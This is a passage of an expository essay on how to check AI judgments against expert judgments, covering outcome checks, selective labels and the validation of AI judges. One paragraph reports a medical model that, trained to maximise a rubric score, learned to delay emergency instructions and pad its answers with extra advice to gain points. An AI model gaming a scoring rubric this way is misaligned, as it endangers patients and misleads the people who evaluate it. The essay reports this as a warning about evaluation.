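Disagreement among models can therefore help an evaluator find hard cases, but it doesn't show why they are hard. A case may have more than one acceptable answer, the right answer may be difficult to find, or the rule may be too vague. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with humans also rose for most of the recent models, in several cases to between 0.54 and 0.64. The improvement among the humans may be exaggerated, because they had written the new instructions and were labelling the same texts again. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is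 better evidence that the old instructions caused some of the disagreement.

The type of disagreement can also point to a policy difference. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three models classified funding descriptions as research, not research or unclear, and their majority label differed from the human reference label on an estimated 41% of descriptions. Most of these disagreements involved vague entries, such as fellowships and endowed chairs, where the models' label was "unclear" and the reference label was "not research". The models may have required more information before ruling research out.

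An evaluator should send expert reviewers the cases on which the models disagree, along with a random sample of those on which the models agree. The random sample is needed because models often share errors. Some cases will remain unresolved even after review, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing an answer. For example, if an insurance policy clearly covers 50 of 100 claims, clearly excludes 35 and could be read either way on 15, the share of covered claims is between 50% and 65%.

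### Does the AI keep its answer and its rule?

An AI's answer deserves less weight if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. An evaluator can test this by running the same case again, rewording the question, reversing the order of the options or changing a student's name. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time under identical conditions, between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages received exactly the same codes, depending on the model. Rewording can have a larger effect, as it did when models interpreted insurance contracts.

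A changed answer doesn't always mean the model is incompetent. Nakamura and colleagues found that small prompt changes affected most models more on the texts that divided the human coders. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's stability on the disputed case with its stability on clear cases. If the model is unstable only on cases that divide experts, the disputed case may be a close one.

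Telling the AI that an expert disagrees is a different kind of test, because an expert's opinion can be relevant evidence. But models can give that opinion too much weight. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) asked five models questions and then told them that an expert disagreed with their answers.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87.3% | 79.3% | 22.7% |
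| Law | 85.9% | 77.0% | 18.7% |
| Science | 86.0% | 82.8% | 8.8% |

Four other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, also became less accurate in all three fields on a smaller set of questions. An AI's decision to defer to an expert therefore does not show that the expert was right. The evaluator should give the AI the expert's reasons without naming their source, and also give it mistaken reasons to see whether it rejects them.

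The evaluator can also check whether the AI consistently applies the rule it gives. Suppose an AI gives a biology answer 1 mark where an examiner gave 2, and explains that it takes off a mark for an incorrect statement. The evaluator writes 20 pairs of answers that differ only in that one answer has an extra incorrect statement. If the AI takes off a mark in 19 of the pairs, its explanation describes how it marks, but if it does so in only 9, the explanation is a poor guide. The examiner should take the same test, since people also give reasons that don't match their behaviour.

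Consistency doesn't make a policy acceptable. A medical coder can have a consistent style that follows the guidelines, but an AI that always coded "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia for outpatients would consistently break one of their rules.

### Does the expert withdraw the judgment?

The most direct way to identify a slip is to show the original expert the case again, with the reasons for the other answer. An expert who says "I missed that line" confirms the slip more convincingly than a third person could. But an expert may also switch answers because the AI's argument is well written, or because agreeing seems easier.

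*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied how experts respond to an AI that is sometimes wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling the experts, though they had warned them that the AI could be wrong. They analysed 26 of these planted errors.

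On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' agreement with the AI averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for scores close to the reference standard. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the close scores. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings after a planted error and 17% after a close score.

The low revision rates don't necessarily mean the experts were stubborn, since an expert who notices that the AI is wrong has no reason to change a score that was already right. The direction of the revisions is more informative. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the wrong score, which is about 4% of all ratings in those cases. After good AI scores, 16% of all ratings improved, so the experts were much more likely to follow the AI when it was right.

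On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. Some of this improvement may come from the reference standard, which one researcher had set after reading the AI's comments. The improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' original ratings as the standard. Practice could also explain part of it, because no group rated the videos a second time without the AI. The experts agreed more with one another afterwards, but reading the same comments could have moved their ratings in the same direction whether or not the comments were right.

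In one case, the AI seems to have been right and the experts wrong. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI identified the mistake. Anyone can check this claim in a textbook, without relying on how persuasive the AI was. Disputes over professional convention are harder to settle, unless the AI can point to a rule or a passage that the expert overlooked.

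A controlled experiment could help show whether an AI's reasons correct experts or merely persuade them. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 300 disputed judgments into three groups of 100. The original experts review the first group again without any reasons and withdraw 8 of their judgments. They review the second group with the AI's reasons and withdraw 30. They review the third with equally fluent arguments for answers that a written rule clearly forbids, and withdraw 14. Rereading alone would explain about 8 of the 30 withdrawals, and persuasive writing about 6 more. The other 16 would be the best evidence that the AI's reasons had corrected the experts.

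This calculation works only if the false arguments are as convincing as the AI's real mistakes. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. If an evaluator used only glaring errors, the experts would resist them easily, and the evaluator would mistake too many of their other withdrawals for corrections.

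## Can later outcomes show that the experts were wrong?

Blind reviewers usually come from the same profession as the experts they review, so they may share its biases. A later event can reveal a bias that the whole profession shares. An *outcome check* compares a judgment with a later event that the judgment should predict. To compare an AI with an expert, the evaluator records both judgments before the event, then checks which one predicted it better in the cases where they differ.

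Suppose a college uses an essay to decide who is ready for its writing course. Students whose essays got a 3 from both the examiner and the AI average 2.4 in the course, where the top grade is 4. Students who got a 5 from both average 3.2. Another 100 students got a 3 from the examiner and a 5 from the AI, and they average 3.1, almost as high as the students with two 5s. The AI's scores therefore predicted this group's grades better than the examiner's did.

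The comparison needs many cases because luck affects each one. A doctor who sends home a patient with a 1% risk of a heart attack may have decided correctly even if the patient has one that night. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions when it discusses scoring decisions by their results.

### Choosing the event

The event also has to match the purpose of the judgment.

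| | Possible outcome | Why the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| House valuation | The resale price | The price also reflects chance and the seller's circumstances |
| Diagnosis coding | A later test that confirms or rules out the disease | The code should record what the doctor stated, even if the doctor was mistaken |
| Essay scoring | The writer's later grades | The score should describe this essay, while grades also depend on effort and teaching |
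| Legal interpretation | Later rulings on the same question | A later ruling, including a reversal on appeal, is another judgment |

Later outcomes correspond most closely to what the experts judged in valuation. A student's later grades are a suitable check on the marking of an essay that decides which course the student takes, but not of one that certifies what the student achieved in the exam. The clearest published cases come from medicine, where patients can report pain and hospitals can trace deaths.

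### Knee pain that the grades did not explain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, using visible features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The grade predicts pain poorly. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier researchers had suggested that factors outside the knee, such as stress, might explain the difference.

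In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested another explanation, that the grade misses physical damage. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, without using the radiologists' grades, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Networks trained on diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grade did, but a network trained on an equally large sample with no Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much.

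The network was still a weak guide to any one patient's pain. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of X-rays, and its model accounted for 14%. That model also flagged 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. This doesn't show that the radiologists missed something in those knees, because Hill and colleagues don't report how many painless grade-0 knees the model flagged. At a similar pain threshold, it flagged 62% of painful knees across all grades and 39% of the others, so it may have caught some of the painful grade-0 knees only because it flags many knees.

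A network can also predict pain without finding anything in the knee. Another network identified, with over 95% accuracy, which clinic had taken an X-ray in this collection. The clinics' patients differed, so a network could use the clinic as a clue to pain. Dartmouth Health describes models that used the same X-rays to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The 2021 team checked for such shortcuts. Its network's predictions still tracked pain within racial and income groups, and the team found no sign that they depended on one clinic. But the team could not identify the features the network used, so radiologists did not learn what to look for.

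### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

Two members of that team, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had already used outcomes to check emergency doctors' decisions. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019) studied 246,265 visits to one hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests are expensive, and the definitive one is invasive. The researchers trained an algorithm, simple by today's standards, to predict from information available on arrival whether a test would lead to treatment.

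Doctors tested many patients who were predictably unlikely to benefit, and 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each additional year of life. Doctors also left many apparently high-risk patients untested. They tested only 38% of patients in the riskiest tenth, which the researchers defined by the risk levels of tested patients.

The second finding did not prove that the doctors were wrong, because they had information the algorithm lacked, such as how ill the patient looked. If the algorithm's predictions were accurate, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have produced 2,738 positives, compared with 266 actual positives among the tested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added data from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who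 had an ECG.

They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious cardiac event in that period is above 2%. Such events occurred in 1.1% of all eligible untested patients, but in 8.3% of the riskiest 0.9% of them.

The doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. In that case, they would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients at that level of risk. The lower rate shows that the doctors had information the algorithm lacked, but it was still more than twice the threshold.

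The strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment. Staff on some hospital shifts tested more patients than staff on others, and patients had little control over which shift they arrived on. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no significant difference to patients. But among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year. This suggests that some of the tests that weren't done would have saved lives, although it can't show how testing would affect patients who wouldn't be tested on any shift.

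Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked for the source of the doctors' mistakes. Among models of the same type, the one that best predicted whom the doctors tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted actual risk used 224. The doctors weighted the factors they used fairly well, though they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and they neglected many smaller factors.

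### Is a journal's decision an outcome?

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models to predict where research papers had been published. To compare the models with experts, they turned 120 management papers into short pitches that contained the research question and theory but not the methods, results, authors or journal. The reference answer for each pitch was its journal's tier. Management experts on the research team had sorted the 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited".

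The models learned from 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the 120 test pitches, with about three ratings per pitch. The panel tied on 31 pitches. For the other 89, the table compares the panel's majority vote with the combined prediction of two trained models.

| | Expert majority right | Expert majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
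| Models right | 24 | 32 |
| Models wrong | 13 | 20 |

The models were right on 63% of the pitches and the experts on 42%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When only one side was right, it was the models 71% of the time. Averaging more human opinions would probably not have closed the gap, because a panel of junior researchers with about 21 ratings per pitch was right on only 41%.

A journal's decision is a judgment by editors and reviewers, so the models had learned to predict one group of experts' decisions better than another group of experts could. These results would show that the second group misjudged the ideas only if the journal's tier measured an idea's quality. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for the field's evaluation, not a measure of true quality, and warn that the models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work.

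The tiers also behave like a convention, because a pitch's tier, unlike an ox's weight, depends on how strict the judges are. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on the recent pitches, compared with 58% for the same kind of model trained on newer papers. The older model called too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to top journals having become harder to get into. It also had fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

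The experts were also answering a slightly different question from the journals, because they saw only the idea behind each paper, while the journals had seen its methods and results. An expert who correctly recognised a good idea would count as wrong if poor data had kept the paper out of a leading journal.

A better outcome to measure would be whether the findings held up when other researchers repeated the work. Gong and colleagues contrast their models with BrainGPT, an earlier model that outperformed neuroscientists at predicting experimental results. Those experimental results did not depend on editors' opinions.

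### Outcomes that nobody sees

*Selective outcomes* arise when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers usually call them "selective labels". In an invented example, 2,000 patients arrive with chest pain, half with a normal ECG and half with an abnormal one. Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG, but they test a patient with a normal ECG only if the patient looks seriously ill.

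| | Tested patients | Blockages among them | Untested patients | Blockages among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 800 | 170 (21%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Normal ECG | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 20 (2.5%) |

The evaluator has results only for the tested patients. An AI trained on those results and given only the ECG will rate patients with normal ECGs as more likely to have a blockage than patients with abnormal ones. It will estimate that 320 (40%) of the 800 untested patients with normal ECGs have a blockage, when only 20 do. An evaluator who checked the AI on other tested patients would find its predictions accurate and might conclude that the doctors had missed hundreds of blockages.

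In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found such a reversal in hospital data. They trained three ECG models to predict which patients who had undergone the invasive test would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, so they tended to rank the safer patients as more at risk.

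The two scores are for different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop. But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the same untested patients, so the ECGs contained useful information about those events. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31.

The problem is common outside hospitals. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists student placement and financial auditing among the fields where it occurs. A college sees writing-course grades only for the students it lets into the course. A low appraisal can stop a sale, leaving no sale price to compare with the appraisal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing an algorithm on approved loan applicants gave a misleading picture of its accuracy for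 all applicants.

The problem remains when an AI makes the decision. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model decides whom to accept and receives outcome data only for those people. A lender using such a model would never find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Without further assumptions, the evaluator can give only a range. In the example, 80 of the 200 tested patients with normal ECGs had a blockage, and the other 800 were not tested, so the total could be anything from 80 to 880. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly offers only partial answers when the human decision-maker had information that the algorithm lacked. To give a single number, the evaluator must assume that testing was effectively random among patients with the same recorded facts.

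The best remedy is to observe some outcomes regardless of the expert's decision. A college could admit to the course a small random sample of students with borderline essays. Where random selection would be unethical, an evaluator can compare strict and lenient decision-makers, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with hospital shifts. Another option is to look for an event that also occurs in unselected cases.

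### Outcomes that the judgment causes

An expert's prediction can make itself come true. If doctors believe that a patient in a coma will not recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then appears to confirm their belief.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because a second arrest or organ failure had intervened. A model that counts all these patients as failures to recover largely learns to predict doctors' decisions to withdraw or limit life support.

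Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models that performed similarly on the patients with known outcomes could give quite different probabilities for the others. When the researchers made their own model agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. For more than half the patients, the evaluator therefore still had to rely on expert opinion, which checking against outcomes is supposed to avoid.

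Weaker versions of this problem affect other fields. A low essay score can put a student in a remedial class, which may improve or harm the student's later writing. A court may repeat an earlier court's reading of a contract only because precedent requires it. Citations are a poor test of editors' judgment because publication in a prestigious journal brings a paper more citations.

### Outcomes that measure something else

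An outcome that is easy to observe can still be the wrong one to check a judgment against. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. At the hospital where researchers studied it, Black patients had lower costs partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Checking its predictions against actual costs would have made it appear to work well.

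Evaluators of medical coding could easily make this mistake. Medicare Advantage uses diagnosis codes to estimate what each member will cost, so evaluators might test whether an AI's codes predict next year's costs better than a human coder's. An AI could improve those predictions by leaving out real illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor, which would make its codes a less accurate record of disease.

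### Applying a convention and improving it

Even a sound outcome check may not show that an expert broke a rule. Suppose an AI reads a hospital record that ends "probable pneumonia", correctly predicts that later tests will rule pneumonia out, and omits the code. It has still broken the coding rule for hospital stays, which requires a code for a probable diagnosis. If this happened often, the agencies that write the guidelines might have good reason to change them, but the AI would be making coding errors until they did.

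An evaluator can ask the AI separately which code the rules require and whether the patient has pneumonia, then compare the first answer with expert coders' answers and the second with later test results. The two questions overlap more in house valuation, because appraisers are trying to estimate market value, so an AI that estimates it more accurately also better fulfills the convention's purpose.

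The heart attack study is mostly about how doctors applied their own convention. Mullainathan and Obermeyer take no position on whether 2% is the right threshold for considering a test. They use it because doctors accept it, and they found that doctors had not tested some patients who were well above it.

The knee study casts doubt on the convention itself. The radiologists may have graded every X-ray correctly, since the Kellgren-Lawrence scale describes visible damage and isn't meant to predict pain. An evaluator who scored the network against their grades would have counted its most useful disagreements as errors.

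The 2021 team estimated that if doctors considering knee replacement used the network's measure instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees classified as having both severe pain and severe damage would rise from 11% to 22%. But the network predicted only who was in pain. The study did not test whether surgery would help the additional patients, which only a treatment trial could show.

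## Can an AI judge replace the expert panel, and does it change the standard?

Experts can't review AI output as fast as AI produces it. Each blind comparison in GDPval took a professional more than an hour. One company's software drafts notes for over a million medical visits a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Evaluators therefore often use an *AI judge*, a language model that scores work against written criteria. Its scores are useful only if they match what the experts would have decided, and evaluators don't always check this. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 involved no human experts in validating the judge. The others used a median of three experts.

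### From expert interviews to an automatic score

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds AI judges, developed one to assess chatbots' answers about the news. Senior experts explained how they assessed actual answers, and the team turned their explanations into written standards. One standard sorts every cited source into six types. Another flags outlets that a government controls, such as RT, but not state-funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

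The team then checked the standards and the judge separately:

1. Two experts independently apply the standards to the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha must reach 0.67, or the team looks for ambiguities in the standards and revises them.
2. A senior expert settles the disagreements, and the AI judge scores the same answers. Its F1 against the settled labels must exceed 0.70.

The F1 threshold is much easier to meet, because F1 doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance. Suppose half of 100 answers are politically neutral. If two experts agree on 72 of the 100, alpha is about 0.44 and the standards fail. If the AI judge matches the settled labels on 72, with its mistakes split evenly between neutral and non-neutral answers, its F1 is 0.72 and it passes.

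| | Alpha between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutral answer | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

Expert agreement clearly meets the threshold only for source type, since the other three intervals extend below 0.67. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that experts agreed less on political lean because it has three categories, but experts agreed most on source type, which has six.

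The published F1 scores also give more weight to common labels. If 5% of sources were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged any would score 0.93. Forum AI's judge did better, with an F1 of 0.95 when both labels count equally. But its sourcing scores for whole answers correlated with the experts' at only 0.37, so it would often disagree with them about which of two answers had better sources.

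The team also had two AI coding agents build judges from a brief description of the task. At spotting bad sources, these judges had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30 with the experts, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the experts' reasoning accounts for the gap. However, the agents had to guess what the experts counted as a bad source, while the expert-guided judge had the definitions and was tuned on labelled examples. Testing a judge that had only the written standards would help to separate the effect of the definitions from that of the tuning.

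### Comparing the model with a member of the panel

A fixed threshold takes no account of how well a human expert would score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether a model represents a group of raters better than one of its members does. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 cases:

1. Leave out one rater.
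2. On each case, count how many of the remaining raters the model matches, and how many the left-out rater matches.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the cost of hiring people.
5. Repeat for every rater. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

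Suppose examiners A and B give an essay a 4, C gives it a 5, and the model gives it a 4. When C and the model are each compared with A and B, the model matches both examiners and C matches neither, so the model does better. When A and the model are each compared with B and C, both match B but not C, so they tie.

Now suppose that over 100 essays, the model does better than A on 20, A does better on 25, and they tie on 55. The model's share is 75% and A's is 80%. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 percentage points for experts, so the model passes if its results against B and C are similar, even though it represents the panel slightly worse than each examiner does. For crowd workers, who cost less, the allowance is only 10 points. A model can therefore trail experts by more than it can trail crowd workers and still pass. That may be acceptable for a research project, but an exam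 board should set the allowance at or near zero.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the older models tested passed with at least one kind of prompt. Results varied by criterion. When rating images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for datasets in which different people rated different cases. They calculate agreement among the humans, replace one human answer per case with the model's, and calculate it again. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only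 when human agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries, where alpha was below zero.

Both tests treat the group's shared view as the target. Calderon and colleagues prove that a perfect model under their test would give the majority answer, or the average for numerical scores. An expert who alone spots something will therefore lose to a model that misses it along with everyone else. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters.

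### When several answers are acceptable

Most validation studies ask each rater for a single answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that this is misleading when the criteria have several valid interpretations. A rater who finds two answers acceptable has to choose one, and people and models may tend to choose differently.

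In an invented example, two AI judges decide whether acid reflux should be coded for each of 100 medical visits. The guidelines give a clear answer in 60 cases and allow either answer in the other 40. When human coders have to choose, they leave reflux out in all 40. Judge A also leaves it out in those 40 but gets 12 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B gets every clear case right but includes reflux in the other 40.

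| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the coders' single answer | 88% | 60% |
| Gives an answer the coders would accept | 88% | 100% |

An evaluator who collected single answers would choose A, although B makes no mistakes. Evaluators can avoid this by asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding an "either" option. They can't infer the acceptable answers later from single choices, because a rater who wrote "no" may have meant "only no" or "no, but yes would be fine".

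An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested this with five older models that rated online comments for toxicity. The dataset contained only single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the judge that ranked first on the usual agreement measure made the same decision as the humans on 55% of comments, while another did so on 84%. When they assumed 20% or less, the best judge ranked first. The harm from using single answers therefore depends on this rate, which nobody had measured.

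### Marking a Polish law examination

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, must draft a judgment in an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the exam. The official committee marked the models' papers out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked the same papers, using the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

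| Model that wrote the paper | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o's marks put the papers within 5 points of one another, while the committee's spanned 29 points, so subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's marks would not fix them. The two sets of marks differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every paper 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every paper 28. The committee had found that the papers misapplied some provisions and cited others that did not exist. Its members had found the papers convincing at first glance and changed their minds only on closer reading.

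Three papers are a very small sample, and all the models are now old. GPT-4o marked no papers by human candidates, so its generosity may be specific to AI-written text. The committee apparently knew that AI had written the papers, which could have made it stricter. It reportedly faulted Claude for naming a one-member panel of adjudicators instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. These comments contradict each other, so either the committee or the researchers' account of its comments must be wrong. But an invented statute is an error under any reading of the convention, and GPT-4o still gave nearly full marks for legal provisions.

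### Medical judges, one criterion at a time

An AI judge can be good at one part of a rubric and poor at another. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had six physicians use a scale from 0 to 3 to score AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases. The researchers tuned an AI judge's instructions separately for each criterion and tested the judge on cases they had set aside. Its average error was 0.50 points for the treatment plan and 0.63 for factual accuracy, but 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion.

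The judge's error of 1.67 points on conclusions is worse than entering 1.5 for every one, which could never be more than 1.5 points off. The figure may include a penalty for reports the judge failed to score, but the result is still very poor. The published averages are also consistent with only six or nine ratings on most criteria, so even the better results are uncertain. Bokov and colleagues nevertheless used the judge to rank eight models, including the judge itself. It came second for its final reports, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured its own work.

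AI judges also differed from clinicians in larger comparisons. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges helped little, as expected when models share errors. In another 2026 study, by Shi and colleagues, AI judges' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians.

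An AI judge's verdicts also depend on how the evaluator asks the question. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of advice on children's health in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when the same judges had to give a pass or a fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of AI scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

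Omissions are especially hard for AI judges to detect. Across eight designs, judges could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, although they were good at noticing added or altered facts. They did somewhat better when they had to check the note for each fact from the conversation.

### When the judge's score changes the system

The errors an AI judge misses do more harm once developers act on its scores. Suppose one version of an AI scribe omits the instruction to seek emergency care from 2% of the notes that need it, while another omits it from 10% but writes more fluently. If the judge's scores reflect fluency but not omissions, the second version will score higher, and a team that follows the scores will release the more dangerous scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge has then become part of the medical intervention it was supposed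 to measure.

In one study, developers trained a medical consultation model to maximize its total score on a rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with additional advice. Its answers became less appropriate than they had been before this training, as measured by physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

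If a judge guided a change, its scores should therefore not be the only evidence that the change worked. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases the developers have never used. The assessors should be independent of the judge's development and not know which version produced each answer. The developers can't keep reusing those cases, because a test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions.

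### When professionals adopt the model's answers

Working with AI can also change what professionals agree on. If their agreement defines correctness, AI helps set the standard that evaluators later use to score it.

Suppose half of all coders include stable reflux in their lists, half leave it out, and a model always includes it. The coders start using the model. Half the time they accept its suggestion without further thought, and otherwise they decide as before. The share who include reflux rises from 50% to 75%, and so does the model's agreement with a randomly chosen coder. Agreement between two coders rises from 50% to 62.5%. A benchmark built from their new work would make the reference standard look more reliable and the model look better, although the model is the same and nobody has learned anything about reflux.

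*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem. *Ambiguity collapse* occurs when a model applies just one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people and procedures that would normally work out what it means. People do this too, but a single model can apply the same reading to an enormous number of cases, often with no identifiable person whose decision can be appealed. If researchers then reuse the model's labels as a reference standard, its first reading can become the default, which moves authority over the convention from the profession to the companies that build the models.

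Their discussion of Snell's trampoline is less persuasive. They argue that asking a model whether the work was "landscaping" assumes there is one correct answer, but Bard answered that it depended on the definition. They also treat disagreement between models as a sign that a principle is open, and say agreement may be worse because it hides the openness, so no pattern of model answers could count against their concern. A better test would be whether human practice has changed, which they hope others will measure.

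Some evidence supports individual steps in the process. In a study by Dong and colleagues, teaching experts agreed more with one another after reading the same AI comments. Separately, AI scribes increased the number of diagnoses in doctors' notes at cancer clinics. Neither finding shows that a profession has changed its idea of a correct answer.

### Is more uniform practice an improvement?

Inconsistency harms people, such as the student whose grade depends on which examiner marks the paper. Where the choice is arbitrary, the purpose of a convention is to have everyone make the same one. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl's in the 1950s, in which simple mechanical rules often outperformed experts' unstructured judgment. Supporters of AI in legal interpretation argue that it would leave judges less room to pick a dictionary that suits the result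 they want.

But Meehl's research concerned predictions, so outcomes could show that the rule was more accurate as well as more consistent. Without outcomes, a uniform practice could be wrong in every case. Uniformity also concentrates the risk. Suppose appraisers' errors have a standard deviation of 6% and no shared bias, while an AI values every home exactly 4% too high. The AI is better for a single home, because its average squared error is 16 compared with the appraisers' 36. Across 1,000 loans, however, the appraisers' errors nearly cancel out, while the AI overstates the total value of the lender's collateral by 4%.

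How the practice becomes uniform also matters. When the agencies that write the coding guidelines choose a rule, they publish it, so coders can see what changed and argue for a different rule. If coders instead gradually adopt the choices a model tends to make, the practice changes without anyone deciding that it should or having to defend the change.

### Panels that work without AI

A profession could detect such a drift by using a panel of experts who judge cases without seeing AI output. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. If panelists saw such suggestions before setting the reference standard, they could confirm the AI's mistakes.

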